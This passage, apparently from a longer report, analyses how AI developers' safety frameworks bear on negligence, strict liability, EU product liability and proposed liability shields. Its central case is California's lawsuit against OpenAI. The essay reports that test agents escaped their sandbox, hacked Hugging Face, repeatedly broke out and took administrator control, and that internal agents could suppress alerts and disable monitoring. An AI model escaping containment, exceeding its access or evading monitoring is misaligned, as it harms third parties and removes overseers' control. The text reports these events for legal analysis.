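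New York is more protective of defendants. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man with Parkinson's disease fell on a woman in the audience while returning to his seat in the dark. She argued that the ushers had broken the opera house's own policy of escorting such patrons. The state's highest court rejected her claim because the policy went beyond ordinary care, and breaking such a policy could not make the opera house liable.

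A framework can also help create a duty. Under a doctrine called negligent undertaking, someone who takes on a task that protects others may have to perform it with reasonable care, usually if their carelessness increased the danger or if people relied on them to do it. A hospital that chose a model because its developer had promised to warn customers about newly discovered flaws could argue that it relied on that promise. A promise that nobody outside the company knew about would support such a claim much less.

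Lawyers have started to plead negligent undertaking alongside older theories. The caption of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists it with negligence, strict product liability and unfair competition. In Hawaii, another plaintiff asked a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company implemented its own published safety framework, as he explains in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

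### What changes under strict liability

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, so a well-run framework is not a defence.

Product liability is partly strict, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective, which can involve questions of reasonableness. In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

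A developer's safety tests could help with the second legal test if they showed that a safer version of the model would have been much less useful, but not if they showed only that the developer tried hard. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a design-defect case, California's Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom to show this kind of trade-off between safety and usefulness, but not to show that the manufacturer had been careful. The claimant had crashed a pickup truck that did not have electronic stability control as standard equipment, and Toyota had pointed out that other manufacturers' trucks didn't either.

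American courts are still deciding whether AI systems are products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

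Even under strict liability, a framework can affect punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. California allows them on several grounds, including conscious disregard for other people's safety. Records showing that a developer followed its framework would be good evidence against such disregard, while a memo in which an executive waived a required test to meet a launch date would be good evidence of it.

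### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, although their insurers or heirs may take over their claims. They can recover for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they used it exclusively for professional purposes, and for damage to data, unless they used it for professional purposes at all. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive after the July attack, both because it is a company and because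 the agents came from an internal test rather than a product on the market.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after sale. The manufacturer's diligence is not a listed factor, but its safety promises could still matter. A company that advertises an assistant as unable to delete files without permission gives customers reason to expect that level of safety.

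Article 11 contains the defences. Two of them matter most for AI:

- **Legal requirements:** the manufacturer is not liable if the defect resulted from obeying the law. A framework that the developer wrote for itself does not qualify.
- **State of knowledge:** the manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was on sale or still under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude this defence for some products.

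A framework is most useful for the second defence, because its evaluation records could help to show that the best available tests had found nothing. But the standard is objective, so the defence would fail if the developer's tests missed a problem that published research had already described, even if the developer followed its framework perfectly. Manufacturers can also usually avoid liability for defects that arose after sale, unless the cause was a software update under their control or their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

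The directive also helps claimants find out what went wrong. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to produce, if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

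A further presumption applies in technically difficult cases. If a claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link despite the disclosed evidence, they need only show that the defect or link was likely. This could apply to many claims about AI, because even the developer may not know why a model did something. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

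Suppose a developer's AI assistant, while managing files on a customer's computer, deletes ten years of family photographs. The developer's evaluations for cyber and biological risks have no bearing on the claim. Breaking a promise in its framework would not trigger the presumption about safety requirements either, because the promise was not mandatory. But the customer could still obtain the test records, and if those records showed that the assistant had deleted files in earlier tests, the developer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

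### Blaming the AI system

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 (2025) added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The section does not make developers strictly liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that someone else was partly at fault. In a lawsuit by Hugging Face, OpenAI could not win just by showing that no employee told the agents to attack. It could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agents to escape, and its records of earlier tests would then be central evidence.

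It is less clear how the section applies when a state sues. It refers to an AI system that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", a term that fits an injured company more easily than an attorney general seeking civil penalties. A judge might well reject the autonomy argument in both cases, because ordinary negligence law already holds people responsible for foreseeable harm from dangerous things they fail to control.

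### Safety promises as deceptive statements

A developer can also face liability for what it told the public, even if its precautions were reasonable. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public. The Attorney General does not need to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property.

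The US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds shows which statements are risky. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software, which American government agencies used. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website claiming that it followed a recognised cybersecurity framework and enforced strong passwords. The commission sued in 2023, alleging among other things that this statement misled investors because employees were discussing serious failures in both areas.

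In July 2024 the judge allowed the fraud claim over that statement to continue. He dismissed claims about the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their general assurances about taking security seriously were too vague for investors to rely on. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, so the allegations never reached trial. A frontier developer's claim that it monitors every test agent is easier to disprove than a general assurance that it takes safety seriously, because its logs can show whether the monitoring happened.

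### California's complaint against OpenAI

Bonta's lawsuit includes claims about deceptive statements and dangerous testing. It arose from OpenAI's internal evaluation of the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' hacking ability by having them attempt "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026).

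The models found weaknesses in the test environment, including a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and used them to reach the internet, according to Scientific American. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and another unknown flaw, the Associated Press reports. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved around 700 agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face contacted it. It made the incident public on 21 July.

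In his complaint, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has tested his allegations. The table compares the assurances he attributes to OpenAI with what he alleges happened.

| Assurance attributed to OpenAI | Bonta's allegation |
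|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly and kept tests under constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources |
| It tested models in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out | Agents got out repeatedly, and in one incident took administrator-level control of critical OpenAI systems |
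| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards used in its public models while training and experimenting |

Bonta adds that OpenAI continued testing despite evidence that its defences were inadequate. The legal value of his allegation about internal policies depends on whether OpenAI had published them. Breaking a policy may show carelessness either way, but it can deceive the public only if they were able to read the policy.

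The other incidents strengthen the state's case only to the extent that OpenAI knew about them. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier ones involving RubyGems (a library of shared code), the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. If OpenAI knew of that intrusion before the July test, its knowledge would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. If it found out only afterwards, the intrusion is more useful as evidence about its monitoring.

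The International Business Times UK points out that the more than 80 losses of control are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the complaint's opening pages do not break the figure down by date.

Bonta brings two legal claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, covers the allegedly misleading statements and the agents' unauthorised access to other systems. The second is public nuisance, which under Californian law means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues, according to the International Business Times UK's summary, that any benefit to society from unsafe testing does not justify the danger it poses to companies, public bodies and people online.

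A company can be liable under nuisance law even if it did not directly injure anyone. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. The companies had to help pay for its removal. Other courts have resisted such claims. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one over opioid marketing because it thought the state was stretching nuisance law to cover an ordinary product. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company's servers interfered with private property, not a public right. Bonta would answer that any computer connected to the internet is exposed to the next escape.

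In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California wants a court order requiring proper monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and restore money that people and organisations lost through the alleged misconduct, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

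At $2,500 per violation, the total civil penalty might be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But a court can count each deceptive communication separately. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California won about $302 million in penalties from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation, because the company had distributed so many misleading brochures and other materials.

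The lawsuit may matter most for the documents it uncovers. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says he received mostly public information and redacted communications. But a settlement before trial could keep most of the evidence out of public view.

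### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. In a longer statement quoted by Smalley, OpenAI said it had since published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which its models act against their instructions.

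These steps may help OpenAI argue that it does not need a court order, but they do little to show that its precautions in July were reasonable. California also generally bars claimants from using repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them.

In a negligence case, OpenAI's objection that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem would be an argument from custom, and Hand's answer to the tug owners would apply. If every developer tested dangerous agents in poorly contained environments, that would suggest OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it would not make the practice reasonable. The argument could also hurt OpenAI, because it is difficult to call a problem unforeseeable when the whole industry has identified it.

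### Florida's lawsuit compared

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The case concerns ChatGPT's alleged effects on users and others, not how OpenAI tested unreleased models. He alleges that the company put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored repeated warnings, and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged self-harm and violence.

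Florida's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and breaches of the state's consumer protection law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation. These claims are also untested.

A safety framework could affect each claim differently. Evidence that OpenAI had followed it would help OpenAI defend against the negligence claim if the framework included the relevant safeguards. That evidence would not defeat the strict liability claim if ChatGPT was defective. For the misrepresentation claim, the court would compare what OpenAI had promised with what it knew.

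### Whether this punishes specific commitments

Like SB 53's penalties, these uses of frameworks give developers a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing agents every week and misses a week creates evidence against itself, which a competitor with a vague policy avoids. The SolarWinds ruling similarly rewarded vagueness. Plaintiffs can also use a developer's honest disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

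The objection is strongest in negligence cases. If reasonable care requires monthly testing, a company that promises weekly tests and runs them every two weeks still tests more often than the law requires. Treating the broken promise as negligence would leave that company worse off than one that promised and ran monthly tests. New York's rule in *Gilson* prevents this result, and a judge elsewhere could largely avoid it by telling the jury that a company's own rules may exceed the legal standard.

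It is weaker against claims of deception. Customers and investors may choose a developer because of its specific promises, and competitors lose business if those promises are false. The developer can avoid liability by changing a promise before breaking it, or by accurately describing it as a target. Lawyers will therefore prefer words such as "aim" and "intend", which make frameworks less useful to outsiders. Legislatures can limit the problem by requiring certain commitments from every developer, so that no company gains an advantage by leaving them out.

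Vagueness also weakens a developer's defense in court. A developer that never wrote down what it would do has little evidence to show a jury that it was careful, a problem Skansen faced in its bribery trial.

### Reasonable care or strict liability

Scholars disagree about whether negligence is the right standard for frontier AI. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), law professor Bryan Choi defends it, partly because it focuses attention on the people who build and manage AI systems and on what they did. A negligence standard also directly rewards developers for taking care. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey argue that existing law already exposes developers to substantial liability, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices.

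Supporters of strict liability doubt that courts can identify the right precautions. A claimant has to name something the developer should have done, and with a new technology even experts may not know what would have worked. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, supported strict liability in a model bill in 2026.

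The economic argument is that negligence law encourages a developer to run a test carefully, while strict liability also gives it a reason to consider whether the test is worth running. In the earlier example of the $2 million isolation system, suppose the test is worth $2.5 million to the developer. Under negligence law, the developer buys the isolation, runs the test and keeps $500,000, because it does not pay for the remaining 1% chance of a $100 million loss. Other people bear that expected cost of $1 million, so the test produces an expected net loss of $500,000 overall. Under strict liability, the developer bears the $1 million itself and cancels the test.

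Critics reply that developers do not capture all the benefits of their work either. If hospitals and researchers gain $5 million from the test, cancelling it would be a mistake. Strict liability could also make a developer pay for harm a user deliberately caused, unless the law limited that liability.

American courts can already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under section 20 of the *Restatement*, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Few companies train frontier models, which helps a claimant meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because nobody has good figures for the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. An intrusion that exposed data but caused no injury or physical damage would probably not qualify.

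Neither approach fully deters developers from risking a disaster that would cost more than their assets, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages in cases where a smaller harm nearly became a catastrophe. Developers would then pay something in advance for disasters whose victims they could never compensate. Insurers would need to tell careful developers from careless ones, so a record of how a developer had run its safety framework could lower its premium even where the record was no defence in court.

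## Liability shields proposed or enacted for AI developers

Several legislatures have considered statutes that would make a developer's safety record a legal defence. The broadest proposals have failed. Those enacted either protect developers only from liability under a state's own AI rules or let a court consider an audit.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, worked out the idea in most detail in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He suggests that a government commission should license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them every year. These bodies would compete for developers' business, and participation would be voluntary. Certified developers would get a safe harbour from tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm, such as negligence) over other people's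 misuse of their models.

If a criminal used a certified model to write malware that shut down a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer, even if a jury would have found the model's filters unreasonably weak. It could sue the criminal, who would probably have no money. The developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw the protection for non-compliance.

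Ball's safe harbour would leave other kinds of liability in place. A developer would remain liable for its own use of its models; Ball's example is a model that escapes a test environment and defrauds people. Developers could also still face claims under consumer protection statutes. The safe harbour would therefore not have protected OpenAI from claims over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whether brought by the victim or by California's Attorney General.

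He singles out misuse because he sees AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. A power company is liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but nobody expects it to be liable when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Negligence law also depends on what harm a company could foresee, and he thinks this test fails for a product as general as intelligence. He imagines someone selling water from a spring that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers do.

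Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame.

The comparison with utilities understates how much control an AI developer can have over misuse. A power company cannot tell a burglar's drill from a carpenter's, but a developer can refuse a request for malware. Ball's own paper lists monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to manipulation among the safeguards for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. Ball would answer that the private bodies' standards can require those safeguards, so that a jury doesn't have to decide afterwards which ones were reasonable.

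Competition between certifiers creates another problem, because developers might flock to the most lenient. Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would strip every developer it had certified of protection. If lax oversight of one developer led to a disaster, its competitors with the same certifier would lose their safe harbour too, so developers would have reason to avoid lax certifiers. He admits this is a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier that covered half the industry.

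Ball would also accept weaker versions. The safe harbour could apply only up to a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, developers would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, the presumption could replace the safe harbour entirely and apply to all tort claims, though he expects some developers would then decline to take part.

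### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar exchange in SB 813 in March 2025. Under the bill, the Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. McNerney's office promised certified developers "certain legal protections". The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself, and Ball was a fellow there.

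The bill's protection was an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, available if the AI system was certified when the injury happened. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield" and advised that certification could become a strategic asset. The defence was broader than Ball's safe harbour, which covered only misuse by others. Developers would also have lost Ball's protection for recklessness or gross negligence, while only intentional misconduct defeated the bill's defence.

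An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) hearing described the bill's liability shield as "near total immunity". Under its reading, the bill would protect both the developer of a certified system and companies that used it. In its example, a company buys a certified driving system, finds serious safety problems, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The analysis warned that users of certified systems would have a reason not to look for dangers, because their findings might later help prove intent.

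McNerney agreed to weaken the shield, and later versions of the bill removed it. The table follows the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption appeared in the 1 May 2025 version, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The 5 January 2026 version, analysed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), replaced the original certifiers with independent verification organisations.

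| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | What the claimant would need |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence for a certified system | Proof of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care | Admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption |
| January 2026 | None | Proof of the ordinary elements of the claim |
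| July 2026, kept in the signed act | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action | Proof of the ordinary elements, with the audit as one piece of evidence |

The May 2025 presumption was already much weaker than the original defence. Under its wording, a claimant could overcome it without proving that the developer was careless. Credible expert testimony that the developer had skipped an obvious test might have been enough, and the case would then have continued as an ordinary negligence claim.

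The legislative documents do not give one reason for dropping the presumption as well, but the shield had few supporters. The 2025 committee analysis listed only Fathom and 21 individuals in support of the bill. Consumer lawyers opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, also opposed it, even though it would have protected technology companies. The Chamber thought the bill's criteria were vague and the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise, and both groups objected that the certifiers would exclude industry.

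By 2026, Anthropic had begun calling for binding tests and audits, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that required them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A legislature that can require audits has less need to offer developers immunity in exchange for agreeing to them. The committee thought the main obstacle was now the lack of rules on who may audit AI and by what standards, and SB 813 became a bill to create those rules.

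The Senate passed the January text by 31 to 7 and the final version by 37 to 0. Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

### What an audit is now worth in a Californian court

The text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) concerns "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a standard identified under the act. The 2025 bill rewarded a certificate, which a developer could get only by passing. Now an audit with bad results is relevant too, and either side can use it. For example, an audit might find that nobody watches a developer's test agents at weekends. If an agent then escapes on a Saturday, the victim will show the report to the jury. If the developer had hired weekend staff by then, it will use the same report to show that it fixed the problem.

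The provision changes ordinary negligence law very little. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met a good safety standard, and that a bad standard should not deprive victims of their rights. The signed act follows that position almost exactly. Under the act, failing to meet a standard also does not by itself create liability.

The provision may matter more in design defect claims, where California courts usually exclude evidence offered only to show that a manufacturer was careful. A developer could argue that the act makes an audit relevant in any "action" over harm from AI. The claimant would reply that an audit still has to bear on the point in dispute, and that a judge can exclude even relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury. No court has had to decide the question.

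No developer can use the provision yet. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for auditors, and working groups must help identify the standards. The audits remain voluntary.

The act defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls needed to comply with state law. Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, an audit of whether it did so could qualify. A jury could learn from such an audit whether the developer followed its framework, but not whether the framework was strict enough.

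### Illinois and the largest disasters

Illinois considered a liability shield for "critical harms" in SB 3444, introduced in 2026. The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. California's SB 53 uses a similar definition of catastrophic risk to decide when developers have extra duties, rather than when they escape liability.

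To qualify, a developer had to have published its safety protocol and transparency reports on its website, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore still qualify. For example, a developer's published protocol might require a test for help with biological weapons, and the team responsible might forget to run it on a new model. If a terrorist then used the model to make a pathogen, the developer would have a strong argument that it had been merely negligent. It could have kept the shield despite breaking its own protocol, because the bill required developers to publish their protocols but did not require an outside auditor to check that they followed them.

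Under the threshold, a developer whose model negligently enabled an attack that injured 20 people would have faced ordinary liability but, oddly, might have owed nothing if the same failure had injured 200. Ball's optional threshold instead removes protection as the harm grows.

One argument for a shield that covers only disasters is that no developer can insure against unlimited losses, and a claim for tens of billions of dollars could destroy a company that had made one mistake. But safety frameworks are meant to prevent these same harms, and the victims would have the greatest need for compensation.

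OpenAI supported SB 3444 in spring 2026 and later disavowed it. Anthropic opposed it from the start, arguing that transparency rules should come with accountability for harm. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires large developers to follow a published framework and pay for yearly outside audits. SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face attack, which fell far below the bill's thresholds.

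### Proposals in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower shield in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, would protect AI developers when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses their product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how a model was trained and tested, and its model specification, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about known errors and limits, and keep that information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

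If a doctor missed a tumour after relying on an AI system's reading of a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. This assumes that the doctor is in the best position to catch the error. Unlike the pedestrian's family in the SB 813 example, the patient would still have someone to sue, and that person would often be insured. But the doctor cannot inspect the model's training or run thousands of tests on it, and might have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have found.

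California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives misdiagnosis as an example of a harm the law covers. The RISE Act, by contrast, would shield the developer from liability in such a case because a human professional made the final decision.

Congress has not passed the RISE Act, and later federal proposals have focused more on audits and on the division of power between Congress and the states. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress extended that restriction to damages claims, developers would get much of the protection in Ball's proposal without the audits it requires.

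In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would create a system of federally licensed verification organisations, which resemble Ball's certifiers. But large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year, and the federal agency could refer problems to the Attorney General. Because the law would require the audits, developers would not need the promise of a liability shield to accept them.

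Anthropic has its own draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. In June it published a policy framework under which independent evaluators would review developers' risk reports and publish their conclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block the release of a dangerous model.

Under such a regulator, a developer whose model had passed a federal test might argue that a jury should not be able to find the same model unreasonably dangerous. American law has precedents for both sides. Federal approval blocks many lawsuits over medical devices, while courts have generally let the families of crash victims sue the makers of certified aircraft. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating which approach it wants.

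### Safe harbours in state law

In 2018 Ohio created an affirmative defence for businesses that follow a written cybersecurity programme, an early model for these laws. The defence covers tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. A business can model its programme on frameworks such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. How extensive the programme must be depends on factors such as the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better security. If the framework changes, the business has a limited time to update its programme.

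Ohio's defence relies on standards that the defendant did not write, so a court can compare a company's password and access controls with a detailed external list. A court cannot make the same comparison with a frontier developer's safety framework, because the developer chose the thresholds and safeguards itself. NIST's risk management framework for AI is a general guide, and it does not specify how well a model may perform on a biological weapons test before the developer must add safeguards.

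Connecticut offers a smaller reward for similar cybersecurity programmes. The state protects a business that had one from punitive damages after a breach, unless the business was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, but the business must still compensate its customers. An AI law modelled on this one would give developers some reason to adopt good standards without denying victims compensation.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a defence written for AI. The Act prohibits developing or deploying AI systems for certain harmful purposes, such as intentionally inciting people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully. A defendant is not liable under the Act if it found its violation through an internal review and substantially complied with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. It can also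 avoid liability if it found the violation through testing or outside feedback, or if someone else misused its system.

A recognised framework therefore helps a company that has found its own mistake, but having the framework on paper is not enough. The defence also applies only to claims under the Texas Act, which only the state's Attorney General can enforce. Someone injured by a chatbot can still sue for negligence or a defective product. A developer that followed NIST's guidance could use that as evidence in such a case but could not rely on the Act's defence.

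Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. A company would have had a defence if it found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The legislature postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026, before those duties took effect, with a narrower law on automated decisions that does not keep the defence. The defence would have covered enforcement by the Attorney General under the Act, but not claims for personal injury.

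### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies that sell AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories that make the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

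Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a developer may rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties for general-purpose models. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. Signing makes dealings with the regulator more predictable, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

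Signing the Code benefits a developer only under the AI Act. The Act does not give signatories immunity from damages claims, and the EU's new product liability directive does not list the Code as a defence. The directive's defence for obeying legal requirements does not help signatories either, because signing is voluntary. Records kept under the Code could still serve as evidence for either side.

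### What a shield does to the incentive to take care

Liability is supposed to make companies spend money on safety when the spending is worthwhile. A shield can interfere with this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has done the minimum needed for certification and its model still has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. Spending another $30 million on testing and security would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $20 million.

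The table shows whether the developer has a financial reason to take extra care beyond the minimum. Under "full liability", the developer pays for any harm, however careful it was. A "minimum shield" protects it once it has done the minimum. A "strict shield" protects it only if it has also taken the extra care, and otherwise it faces full liability.

| Rule | Expected payment without extra care | Expected payment with extra care | Saving | Worth $30 million? |
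|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, developer can pay $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Full liability, developer can pay $5 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | No |
| Minimum shield | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Strict shield, developer can pay $10 billion | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | Yes |
| Strict shield, developer can pay $5 billion | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | Yes |

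The minimum shield removes the incentive entirely. SB 3444 would have had this effect in the example, unless omitting the extra care was reckless. The original SB 813 would have had it too. Ball's safe harbour would do the same for misuse, unless the harm exceeded the threshold at which protection ended.

Full liability also fails if the developer has too few assets. A company with $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so it leaves half of the potential harm out of its calculations. In this example, it needs at least $6 billion before the extra care saves it $30 million.

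The strict shield gives even the poorer developer a reason to take care, which is the best argument for Ball's approach. By spending $30 million, the company avoids $50 million in expected payments, so the shield is worthwhile as long as audit fees stay below $20 million. Negligence law can produce the same figures, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. In the table, the poorer developer fails to take care because under full liability it pays something whether or not it does.

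But someone has to know that the extra $30 million is worth spending. Under the strict shield, the certifier must write the precaution into its standard, while under negligence law, a court must recognise afterwards that it was missing. The developer probably knows its model better than either of them. If it discovers a useful safeguard that the certifier has not thought of, a shield gives it no financial reason to adopt or mention it, whereas full liability does, provided the company has enough money to pay damages.

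The example leaves out other reasons to be careful. A developer that caused a disaster would lose customers and perhaps its freedom to operate, and its managers presumably do not want to hurt anyone. These pressures reduce the damage a weak shield can do, though they are least reliable when a company is racing competitors to release a model.

### Predictability and the price that victims pay

Supporters of shields say developers need to know what the law expects before something goes wrong. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and most cases settle without creating a precedent. Ball fears that one bad ruling by a court with no expertise in AI could set the American industry back for months while China catches up. He points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, day-care centres and others to find affordable insurance.

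A shield makes the law more predictable for the developer by making victims bear losses that the developer might otherwise have to pay. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis objected that immunity forces injured people to absorb costs for which they are not responsible. A legislature could reduce uncertainty with less burden on victims by defining the required safeguards more clearly, capping punitive damages, or giving a good audit more weight as evidence while letting the case go ahead.

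The other main argument for shields is that they encourage developers to let outsiders audit them. Audits are expensive and may reveal embarrassing facts, so a developer that volunteers for one should perhaps get something in return. California's experience gives this argument some support. The Assembly committee counted several attempts to require AI audits over two years, and none had become law as of July 2026. A reward might have persuaded companies to accept audits voluntarily.

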